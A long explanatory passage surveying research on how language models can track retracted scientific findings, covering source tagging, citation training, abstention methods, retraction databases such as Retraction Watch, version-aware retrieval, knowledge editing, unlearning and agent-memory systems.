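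In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the idea on larger models, with 600 million to 8 billion weights. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left it out for the last 10%, because models trained only on text with domain names did badly without them.

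Their main model, with 1.6 billion weights, averaged 56.7% on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, but they found gains at every size and on three collections of web text.

They then replaced each domain name with a random string, and the average stayed at 56.7%. Knowing which pages came from the same place was therefore enough, and the model didn't need to recognise Wikipedia or know its reputation. The researchers suggest that the model may learn by itself which groups of pages are useful, or may better organise what it learns. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

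A model trained this way also responds to domain names in a prompt. On a test of everyday reasoning, the 1.6-billion-weight model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had learned something about how text from these sites differs. But a retracted paper keeps its address, so the domain name would be the same for a 2025 copy of Wang and Fan's paper and the 2026 version marked as retracted.

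Of the ten tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring whether source names help a model reject false claims. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but with at most 1,000 questions and one training run, that difference could easily be chance. TruthfulQA's misconceptions are also mostly older and better known than a recent retraction.

### Later tests of source names

Later experiments found that this kind of tagging helps only under some conditions. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained information about documents sped up training, and that combining two helpful types of information gave no further benefit.

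These results give developers little reason to add status tags. A tag with only two values, "retracted" and "not retracted", is coarse, and nearly every document would have the same one. It would be unlikely to speed up training or raise a general test score, even if it improved answers about withdrawn papers. A developer would have to add the tag specifically to improve those answers, and test them separately.

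Source information can also have a drawback when prompts are short. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated from known rules. Adding information about each text in pretraining improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, because the models became worse at inferring the type of text from a few words. Gao and colleagues' ten-test averages came from prompts with five worked examples, so they may not predict how a model handles a user's one-line question about a medical finding.

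None of these experiments reached the scale of a commercial model, and none measured whether the model treated withdrawn claims differently. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, gives some reason for caution about a general solution. Models had difficulty with a fairly simple task of weighing sources, and the paper predicts that teaching them better judgement without overfitting to the sources used in training will be hard.

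### Citing a document from memory

A model could also learn to name the training document that supports its answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), using TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier. For example, a document stating that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh", formed from the surnames of the people in it.

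The training had two parts:

1. The researchers continued TinyLlama's pretraining on all the documents, with the identifiers included in the text.
2. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents. Each example gave the answer and then the identifier, so the model learned to cite.

They tested it on questions about the other half. It had read these documents and their identifiers but had never practised citing them.

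With one identifier at the beginning or end of each document, the model learned the facts but seldom cited the right document, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole text, whereas a question concerns a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. With random eight-digit identifiers, that share fell to 39.8%.

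Repeating the identifiers added about 80% more tokens to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. The training text also had to include copies of each document with its sentences reordered. A version that needed less training compute put the identifier only at the end of each document and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it, which made every answer longer.

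### From invented biographies to scientific papers

Real documents are longer and less regular, and several can contain the same fact. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the text did little by itself, so they also generated practice material from the documents. This included questions about the contents of a named document, and exercises that combined several documents and had answers with citations.

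The table gives the percentage of the larger model's citations that were correct. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation was correct if it supported the statement. For the other two, it had to point to the document the question came from.

| Documents | Title added to the text | Title and practice material |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
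| New invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Citation accuracy started higher on Wikipedia because article titles are often just the name of the subject, so a model can guess them. GPT-4.1 gave much better answers about the scientific papers than the Qwen models did, but none of its citations matched the right paper. The citation comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4.1, since the researchers restricted the Qwen models to a list of real titles but couldn't do the same with GPT-4.1.

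The practice material contained seven times as many tokens as the original documents, but repeating the originals more often was no substitute for it. In a separate test on the invented documents, repetition raised the share of titles the model could recall when given a full document from 27.0% to 74.6%. When the model had to find the title from a question and its own answer, repetition lowered its success rate from 7.8% to 6.0%, while the practice material raised it to 54.2%. Models thus seem to need training to use a source label, in addition to seeing the label with the text.

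### A correct citation to a retracted paper

Both citation experiments score an answer on whether the cited source supports it. A retracted paper still supports its own finding, so a model that reports Wang and Fan's effect of 0.867 and cites their meta-analysis would get full marks. The citation shows where the model found the claim, but not whether the journal later retracted the paper.

The one exception is that the citation would include the word "RETRACTED:" if titles serve as identifiers and developers collected the marked version of the paper.

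A citation gives a reader or a program something to look up, but at the accuracy in the table, about two-thirds of citations to scientific papers would name the wrong paper. If a model repeats a retracted finding but cites a sound paper on the same subject, a check of that paper will find no problem. Even a correct citation may lead to a review that repeats the finding and may never be retracted itself. In the case study, for example, 23 articles relied on a retracted paper without citing it.

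Khalifa and colleagues suggest limiting the cost by training models to cite only sources that developers know to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This would cover far fewer retracted papers directly, and Wikipedia can take years to correct its references to them.

### Rewarding abstention or filtering answers

Developers can use the penalty rule from the previous section to train a model as well as to score it. The rule becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Terven and colleagues compared this training with a separate filter, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions.

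Their reward was a rescaled version of the penalty rule. At a confidence threshold of t, a right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong answer lost t points and an abstention earned zero. The researchers ran four versions of the training three times each. In one version, the prompt stated different thresholds but the penalty stayed the same, to test whether linking the two mattered. None of the changes they compared gave a consistent improvement.

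The filter left the original model unchanged. A copy of the model with a small set of additional trained weights, called a selector, read each question and proposed answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The system showed the answer if this estimate exceeded the threshold and otherwise replied "IDK". The baseline filter used the original model's own estimate, which the researchers had adjusted to match that model's actual success rate.

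On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selector answered more questions and got a smaller share of its answers wrong. The figures below are averages over two thresholds, with the right and wrong answers calculated from the published rates.

| Per 100 questions | Original model's confidence | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 20.2 | 30.9 |
| Right | 15.6 | 26.4 |
| Wrong | 4.6 | 4.5 |

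The selector found about eleven more right answers for the same number of mistakes. It did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a different set of questions, where it beat the baseline filter but scored lower than a system that never answered. The experiment can't show that filters are generally better than rewards, because the selector trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning on only 504. Another project, TruthRL, has reported gains from rewarding abstention with different data and settings.

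### Asking for caution in the prompt

Researchers can state the rewards in the prompt instead of training the model on them. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models for their confidence, gave them principles such as "do not make assumptions without evidence", and told them they would score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Whenever a model abstained, they then made it guess, to see whether its answer would have been right.

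GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions under these instructions. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong but only 19% of those that would have been right. Just telling models to say when they didn't know was less dependable. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of its right answers, and Llama 3 8B answered almost nothing.

Under the announced scoring, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64.5% of the time and averaged 0.29 points, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining, which gives 0.4 points. For GPT-5 mini, showing the same number of answers but choosing those with the highest stated confidence also produced slightly fewer errors than Zong and colleagues' method, though their method did better on the other two models.

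### An abstention signal that comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the internals of ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights to find where the choice between answering and abstaining originates. Just before a model begins its reply, it assigns a score to every possible first token. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a token that begins an abstention from the highest score for any other token. A positive result predicts that the model will answer, and this prediction matched the actual reply 97.6% of the time.

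The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

The researchers then searched each model for the components that affected this choice, which were typically about 5% of those they examined. Components that favoured answering tended to act in the earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the effect.

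Strengthening the abstention components hardly reduced unsupported answers, even when the researchers multiplied the components' output by 1,000. A small classifier that read the whole group's activations worked better. It made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did by default, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Like Terven and colleagues' selector, it used information in the model to decide separately whether to answer.

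The unanswerable questions in these tests either had no definite answer or came with a text that lacked the necessary information. A question about a retracted finding differs because the model's training data contain a clear and often repeated answer, so there may be no abstention signal for a classifier to find.

### Well calibrated and out of date

Calibration doesn't solve this problem either. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2025 and it states 1,000 published findings, each with 90% confidence. According to an answer key from the same month, 900 are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated. During 2026, journals retract ten of the 900 because of errors. If a tester counts those ten as wrong, the model is right 89% of the time and still looks well calibrated.

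The model remains 90% confident in each of the ten retracted findings. A filter with a threshold of 85% would show all ten, and raising the threshold to 95% would hide the other 990 findings as well. The model's confidence fairly reflects what its sources supported in December 2025, but it doesn't distinguish the retracted findings from the rest.

Training on an old answer key could make this worse, because the model would be rewarded for stating a withdrawn finding and a selector would learn to let it through. Both methods could account for retractions if someone updated the labels, but Terven et al. and Zong et al. used ordinary factual questions, so their results cover only accuracy.

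### When the status changes after training

Before Wang and Fan's paper was retracted, a model could have been trained on it with a source tag naming a respected publisher, learned to cite it by its full title and become well calibrated on the education research of 2025. The tag, the citation and the model's confidence would all have been accurate when training ended, but the retraction would not have changed any of them.

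Developers could update the tag in their training data within minutes, but the model would not change until they trained it again. A model trained on tagged documents may not have a stored label that they could switch from "published" to "retracted", since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found no trace of the tag when they probed the model in their main experiment. Further training can also do harm. Tian and Rizoiu found that a correction restored a model's direct answers but damaged its performance in a game that depended on the same facts. Journals retract papers throughout the year, so a model that relies only on its weights will miss some retractions, however well its developers labelled the original data.

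## Retrieval, retraction databases and editable memory

Some AI tools keep the status of papers in a database and look it up when a user asks a question, because a database entry can be updated on the day a journal retracts a paper, without retraining any model. The lookup helps only if the tool finds the right record and includes the result in its answer.

### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a student asks a research assistant whether ChatGPT improves learning, and the assistant's search returns Wang and Fan's paper. A retraction check could then run as follows:

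1. The software reads the paper's DOI from the search result.
2. It searches a retraction database for that DOI.
3. If it finds a record, it reads the type of notice, the date and the reason.
4. It removes the paper from the results, or adds a label such as "Retracted in April 2026. Do not count this paper as evidence."
5. It passes the remaining text and labels to a language model, which writes the answer.

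Crossref, the organisation that registers DOIs for academic publishers, acquired the Retraction Watch database in September 2023 and made it free to use. *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports that Crossref then had about 14,000 retractions on record and Retraction Watch had 43,000, or about 50,000 in total without duplicates. A tool that used only Crossref's own records would have missed more than two-thirds of them.

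Developers can download the whole database or have their software query Crossref for individual papers. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* page, each entry in the download has fields for the paper's title, its publication and retraction dates, the DOIs of the paper and the notice, the reasons for the notice, and its type. The type can be a retraction, correction, expression of concern or reinstatement. Since papers can be reinstated, a tool must also be able to remove a label it added earlier.

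The same retraction can appear twice in Crossref's query results, once from the publisher and once from Retraction Watch. In the example in Crossref's announcement of this service, the publisher's entry has the DOI of the retracted paper, while the Retraction Watch entry has the DOI of the notice. This may be an error in the example, but a program that checked only the Retraction Watch entry would not match the retraction to the paper.

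### Where the check can fail

When a paper has no DOI, the Retraction Watch file leaves the field blank or marks it "unavailable", and software has to match titles instead, which is less reliable. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used titles and years to look for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models. A first check found 25 of 30 matches correct, and a larger one found 145 of 150. The researchers had left out short and duplicate titles, so a tool that must match every title would probably make more mistakes, each of which could mark a sound paper as retracted.

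The database may also lack the retraction. In *Comparing the performance of Retraction Watch Database, PubMed, and Web of Science*, Sebo and Sebo (2025) searched for retracted papers in 131 leading medical journals and found 878 in at least one of the three databases. Retraction Watch had 92.8% of them, PubMed 86.3% and Web of Science 83.6%. The true shares are lower if there were retractions that all three missed. Retraction Watch's coverage ranged from 75% to 99% between medical fields. A tool would therefore do better to combine several databases than to treat a missing record in one as proof that a paper is sound.

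A program can also misread a record it finds. OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, used Retraction Watch data to mark each paper as retracted or not. According to Portenoy's *Retractions data update* (2024), OpenAlex wrongly labelled about 2,300 papers as retracted when they had received only corrections or expressions of concern. It has since fixed those labels. In the 2026 study of training data, OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. Publishers had retracted all 397 at least two years earlier, so the result doesn't show how quickly OpenAlex picks up a new retraction.

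Retractions can also reach a tool late. Retraction Watch updates its data every working day, but a tool's copy stays the same until its operator downloads a new one. If the operator does this on the first day of each quarter, a retraction on 22 April won't appear in the tool until 1 July, ten weeks later. Retraction marks can also disappear. A dataset linked to *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2023) lists papers that Crossref marked as retracted in April 2023 but no longer did in July 2024.

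The search may return a preprint instead of the journal article. A preprint has its own DOI, so a lookup of that DOI can miss a retraction of the published version. Avissar-Whiting (2022), in *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, checked preprints on three servers against Retraction Watch's data from November 2021 and found 30 whose journal versions had later been retracted. Only 11 of these preprints clearly showed the retraction. The servers had already linked all 30 to their journal articles, and preprints without that link are harder to check.

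bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) announced that the server would add "Withdrawn:" to the title data of withdrawn preprints. This would help software that reads titles, but a journal's retraction doesn't automatically withdraw the preprint. Only five of Avissar-Whiting's 30 preprints had been withdrawn.

Even a perfect retraction lookup can clear a paper that cites a retracted study. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, found that 2.1% of 10.5 million biomedical papers, or about 220,000, cited a paper that a journal had retracted by January 2024. Many may cite the retracted work only in passing or as a warning, so a tool should not discard them all. It could check their reference lists and tell the user which retracted papers they include. A tool built on a collection like peS2o would need to get the references elsewhere, because only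 3 of 3,001 papers examined there still had a reference section.

### Removing a paper or labelling it

Removing a retracted paper prevents the model from quoting it, but also removes the information that a journal withdrew it. The model may have learned the finding in training and may still repeat it. If the student asks about Wang and Fan's paper by name, removal is the wrong choice, because the student needs to know about the retraction.

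How a tool should treat a retracted paper also depends on why it was retracted. Among the 12,651 possible matches in peS2o, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and a notice can give several reasons. A tool could exclude a paper's result from its evidence when the notice cites errors, but keep the finding and count it once when the notice cites duplicate publication. If the notice gives no clear reason, a label is safer than a guess about whether the finding still holds.

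Some document filters have a fallback that would be harmful in a retraction filter. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) includes a method in which a language model selects the documents worth keeping and removes outdated or untrustworthy ones. If the model selects none, the software passes all the documents to the next step. A retraction filter with this rule would restore a withdrawn paper whenever it was the only one the search had found. It would be better to pass on an empty result with a note to explain what the filter removed.

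A retraction label needs to state the consequence of the retraction. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, dates alone had little effect on how models used an old document, but large models responded almost perfectly to an explicit statement of when the evidence stopped applying. "Do not count this paper as evidence" is therefore likely to work better than a retraction date. The experiment concerned outdated facts, so the wording still needs testing on retracted papers.

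The label can also get lost after the lookup. Some tools first summarise each paper and then combine the summaries into an answer. If a summary omits the label stored with the original file, the model that writes the answer receives the finding without the label. Software can reduce this risk by attaching the label to every summary and checking the references again in the finished answer. The second check would still miss a finding that the answer repeats without a reference.

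### Retrieval that keeps track of versions

Many search systems turn a question and each passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and return the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the search needs other information to identify the current one.

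*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that tracks versions of documents. A language model first identifies each document's title and version. The software then puts the versions in order and records what changed between them, using a changelog or a direct comparison of the texts. When a user asks a question, the model decides whether it concerns the content of a document, the list of versions or a change, and the software searches the relevant part of the collection.

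The researchers tested VersionRAG on 100 questions about software documentation. The table shows the number of correct answers with DeepSeek-R1 70B as the language model, calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of question | Questions | Ordinary retrieval | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, with no particular version needed | 40 | 35 | 36 |
| Content of a particular version | 20 | 11 | 20 |
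| Which versions exist | 20 | 7 | 20 |
| What changed between versions | 20 | 5 | 14 |

VersionRAG answered 90 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 58 for ordinary retrieval and 64 for GraphRAG, a system that links people, things and concepts but not versions. Huwiler and colleagues describe the 58% as accuracy on version-sensitive questions, but it includes 40 questions that didn't depend on a version. On the other 60, ordinary retrieval got 23 right (38%) and VersionRAG got 54 (90%), so nearly all of the improvement over ordinary retrieval came from the questions VersionRAG was designed for.

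The advantage was smaller with Llama 3 8B, a weaker model. VersionRAG answered 55 of the 100 questions correctly, compared with 47 for ordinary retrieval. The smaller model more often misclassified the type of question, which sent the search to the wrong part of the collection.

Huwiler and colleagues suggest that VersionRAG could work for scientific papers, but they tested it only on software documentation. A new software version replaces an old one and usually has a number, whereas a retraction notice contains no corrected finding and may not mention the original one. A similar system could store the retraction as a change to the paper, but it would first have to match the notice to the right paper and detect that no new version had replaced that paper.

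*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes another design, a fixed rule that drops a fact once a newer one has superseded it, before the model sees it. Retrieval took about 2.1 seconds, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for methods that used a language model to rank or verify the results. In the same work, ordinary retrieval systems lost up to 14 percentage points of accuracy when a benchmark stopped marking old facts in the text. The marks had made the benchmark too easy, but a tool for real users should make outdated facts easy for the model to identify.

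### Announced checks and tested ones

Companies' descriptions of their retraction checks can explain where the data come from, but they don't show how many retractions the checks catch. Inera's *Introducing enhanced retraction detection, including matching against the Retraction Watch database* announces that Edifix, its program for checking reference lists, warns users about retracted and withdrawn articles. Inera recommends turning on the links to both PubMed and Crossref for the most complete results.

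Manusights, a company that offers a free reference check, says its analysis of citations to retracted papers misses retractions that are in Crossref but not yet in the Retraction Watch database. The company doesn't say how many it misses.

Consensus is an exception because MIT Technology Review tested it before and after it added retraction data. Consensus cited far fewer retracted papers in the second test, but it still cited some. A company could publish more informative results by testing its tool on a random sample of retractions and reporting separate figures for recent retractions, preprints and papers without DOIs.

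### Predicting which papers journals will retract

A lookup can only find a retraction that has already happened. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that estimates whether a biomedical paper is likely to be retracted. The model reads the title, the abstract and metadata, including the journal's ranking, the average number of citations to work from the authors' institutions, and reputation levels based on the authors' citation records.

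Chen and colleagues collected 12,192 papers from PubMed and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 of them to predict whether a journal had retracted a paper and to explain each prediction. They tested it on a general set of papers and on four sets about types of cancer that the training papers had not covered.

Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged papers that journals had retracted, and recall is the share of retracted papers that the model flagged:

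F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Pub-Guard-LLM had an average F1 of 76.2%, compared with 66.9% for the best of the other models. Without the added reputation data, its score was 66.5%.

Between 22% and 39% of the papers in the test sets were retracted, a far higher share than in ordinary research, so the result looks better than it would in practice. If a model has 76% precision and 76% recall on a set in which 25% of the papers are retracted, it wrongly flags 8% of the sound papers. The table applies the same error rates to 100,000 papers.

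| Share of papers that journals retract | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19,000 | 6,000 | 76% |
| 1% | 760 | 7,920 | 9% |
| 0.041% | 31 | 7,997 | 0.4% |

The last rate comes from Mohasel Arjomandi, who followed the 10.5 million biomedical papers from February 2024 to October 2026. Journals retracted 4,323 of them in that time. More retractions will probably follow, but even if journals eventually retracted 1% of the papers, more than nine in ten warnings would be false.

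Mohasel Arjomandi also ranked the papers by their links to work that was already retracted. Journals later retracted 0.9% of the 1,000 papers with the highest predicted risk, about 22 times the average rate. This ranking could help an editor decide which papers to examine first, but 84% of the papers that were later retracted cited no retracted work.

A prediction of retraction can also reflect how publishers behave. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) found retraction rates from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. This gap may come partly from differences in paper quality and partly from how actively publishers look for problems and retract papers. A model trained on past retractions learns from both, so it may give a low risk to a faulty paper whose publisher rarely retracts anything.

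Chen and colleagues looked for bias by comparing the model's predictions for papers with similar titles and abstracts but different reputations. They found signs of bias related to low-ranked journals in 46.1% of 2,192 papers and none related to high-ranked journals. Giving the model related papers to compare cut the total number of such cases by 81.5%, but the F1 score fell to 49.9%. Having models argue for and against each paper cut the cases by 30.5% and kept the F1 score at 73.5%.

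Pub-Guard-LLM's explanations need similar caution. To create the training examples, the researchers told a larger model whether each paper had been retracted and asked it to argue firmly for that outcome. Pub-Guard-LLM learned from those arguments, which may not match the journal's reasons. GPT-4o rated the explanations for relevance and coherence, which don't guarantee accuracy.

Chen and colleagues warn against using the model to accuse researchers of misconduct or automatically reject papers. A research tool should also keep its predictions separate from its retraction records. Users can verify that a journal retracted a paper, but a "high risk of retraction" is an estimate, and a label that merges the two could make a sound paper look discredited.

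### Editing a model's weights

Developers can also try to change what a model has already learned. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, while knowledge editing aims to change one fact and leave the rest alone. Editing suits a simple replacement, such as the name of a company's new chief executive.

Some editing methods treat part of the model as a table that links a subject to information about it. In a simplified version, W is a grid of weights, k is the list of numbers that represents the company at that point in the model, and v is the output that would lead to the new chief executive's name. The edited weights are

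W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ ÷ (kᵀk)

The part in brackets is the difference between the output the developer wants and the current one. With the new weights, the input k produces exactly v. For any other input q, the output changes by that difference multiplied by kᵀq ÷ kᵀk, which measures how much q overlaps with k, so an input with no overlap is unaffected. Methods such as ROME (rank-one model editing) refine this calculation to limit the effect on other inputs.

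The formula also shows why an edit can change too many answers or too few. The input for a similar company may overlap with the input for the first one, so answers about the similar company could change too. A question that refers to the first company indirectly may produce an input with little overlap and still get the old name.

A retraction is harder to express as an edit because it may provide no new answer. If a developer replaces "ChatGPT has a large positive effect on learning" with "ChatGPT has no effect", the model will learn another unsupported claim. The developer could instead add the fact that a journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper, but the model would still have to connect that fact to a general question about ChatGPT and learning. The weights would also have no dated history that someone could inspect or restore.

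### Removing the influence of a paper

Machine unlearning, by contrast, aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain documents. Corrective unlearning applies this to data that turn out to be wrong or manipulated, often when developers have found only some of the bad data. The most direct method is to remove the documents and retrain the model from scratch. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing model, for example by training it to assign lower probability to the unwanted text while keeping its other abilities.

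*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that the peS2o collection contains about 12,229 of the retracted papers in its search. In 79% of the 145 confirmed matches, nothing else in the collection mentioned the retraction. A developer could use an outside index such as OpenAlex to identify and remove most of these papers. But hundreds of other documents may repeat a much-cited paper's findings, and a model could still learn the claims from them.

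Unlearning can reduce a claim's influence, but if it succeeded completely, it would also delete the claim's history. A model that behaved as if it had never encountered Wang and Fan's paper could not warn a student that a journal had withdrawn it. To keep that history, developers would need to store it elsewhere or train the model on documents about the retraction.

### Facts in an external memory

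A system can keep facts in a database and give the model only those relevant to the question. Developers can then change a fact without altering the model's weights, and they can keep the old version with a record of when it stopped being valid. Agent-memory systems similarly store facts and instructions that AI agents use in later conversations and tasks.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested how five of these systems handle a withdrawn fact. In most of the tests, an organisation had replaced a rule allowing a harmful action with one that prohibited it. For example, an old rule let one reviewer approve a software release, and the new rule did not. The researchers stored both rules, asked an ordinary question and gave the retrieved text to an agent.

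| System | What happened to the old fact | What an application received |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | The system kept it and marked it as no longer valid | The old fact, by default |
| Zep | The system kept it and marked some parts as no longer valid | The old fact, without its status |
| mem0 | The system kept it, with an expiry date only if the developer supplied one | An expired fact only if the developer changed a setting |
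| langmem | The system sometimes overwrote it | No record of the withdrawn fact |
| cognee | The system deleted its data and loaded the new version | No record of the withdrawn fact |

Keeping a withdrawn fact was risky because the systems did not always use its status when they searched. Two of them returned both the old rule and the new one, and ranked the old one first in every scenario. The agents received only the text of the rules, so they could not see which one had been withdrawn, and they took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

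Shen and colleagues also built a guard that checks each record before the agent sees it. The guard can withhold a withdrawn fact if the memory system reveals the fact's status or if the old and new facts state incompatible values. Comparing values would be less useful for retractions, because there may be no new value to compare. The guard also hides the old fact, whereas a research tool would sometimes need to show it with a warning.

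### A record for a contested claim

A more suitable record would keep the claim, its source and each change in its status. The record for the claim that ChatGPT has a large positive effect on learning performance, from Wang and Fan's paper, could look like this:

| Date | Status | Source of the status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Unverified | The published paper | Nobody had published an independent check |
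| Summer 2025 | Disputed | Ingebrigtsen and Lukic's critique | Errors in the numbers taken from other studies |
| April 2026 | Retracted | The journal's notice | Discrepancies in the meta-analysis |

The retraction adds a row and leaves the earlier ones in place. A tool can then use the last row to answer a question asked today, or an earlier row to explain why someone cited the paper in 2025. It should also record when it last checked for changes, since an old "unverified" status might only mean that nobody has checked again.

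The Retraction Watch data could supply most of the last row, but they describe papers rather than individual claims, so someone would still have to write down the claim and find other papers that rely on it. Crossref also notes that the data on corrections and expressions of concern are less complete than the data on retractions. Recording disputes would require other sources and more human judgement.

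Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit, already has a way to keep rejected statements. Each statement gives a property of an item, such as the capital of a country, and can include references and further details. Each is also ranked preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors can use "preferred" for the best current value and "deprecated" for a statement that they no longer consider correct. A value that was once true, such as a former chief executive, can keep its normal rank and have an end date.

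In the invented example of compound K, suppose a Wikidata statement that the compound treats high blood pressure rests on one paper. If a journal retracts that paper because of errors, the Wikidata entry could change.

| Part of the entry | Before the retraction | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Compound K treats high blood pressure | Unchanged |
| Rank | Normal | Deprecated |
| Reference | The original paper | The original paper and the retraction notice |
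| Reason for the rank | None | The journal retracted the supporting paper |

An editor would also mark the paper's own entry as retracted. Neither change would update the other statements that cite the paper, so an editor or a program would have to find those too.

If a second, sound trial also supported the statement, the editor should keep the normal rank and remove the retracted paper as a reference. Ranks apply to whole statements, so deprecating this one would discard the second trial's evidence too. A disputed statement can also keep its normal rank, with a note naming who disputes it, because Wikidata has no separate rank for disputes.

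The usual shortcut for querying Wikidata returns only the highest-ranked statements and leaves out deprecated ones. A tool that used it would no longer list compound K as a treatment for high blood pressure, but it would not receive any information about the retraction. To tell a user about the retraction, the tool would have to request the full statement, including its rank, its references and the reason it was deprecated.
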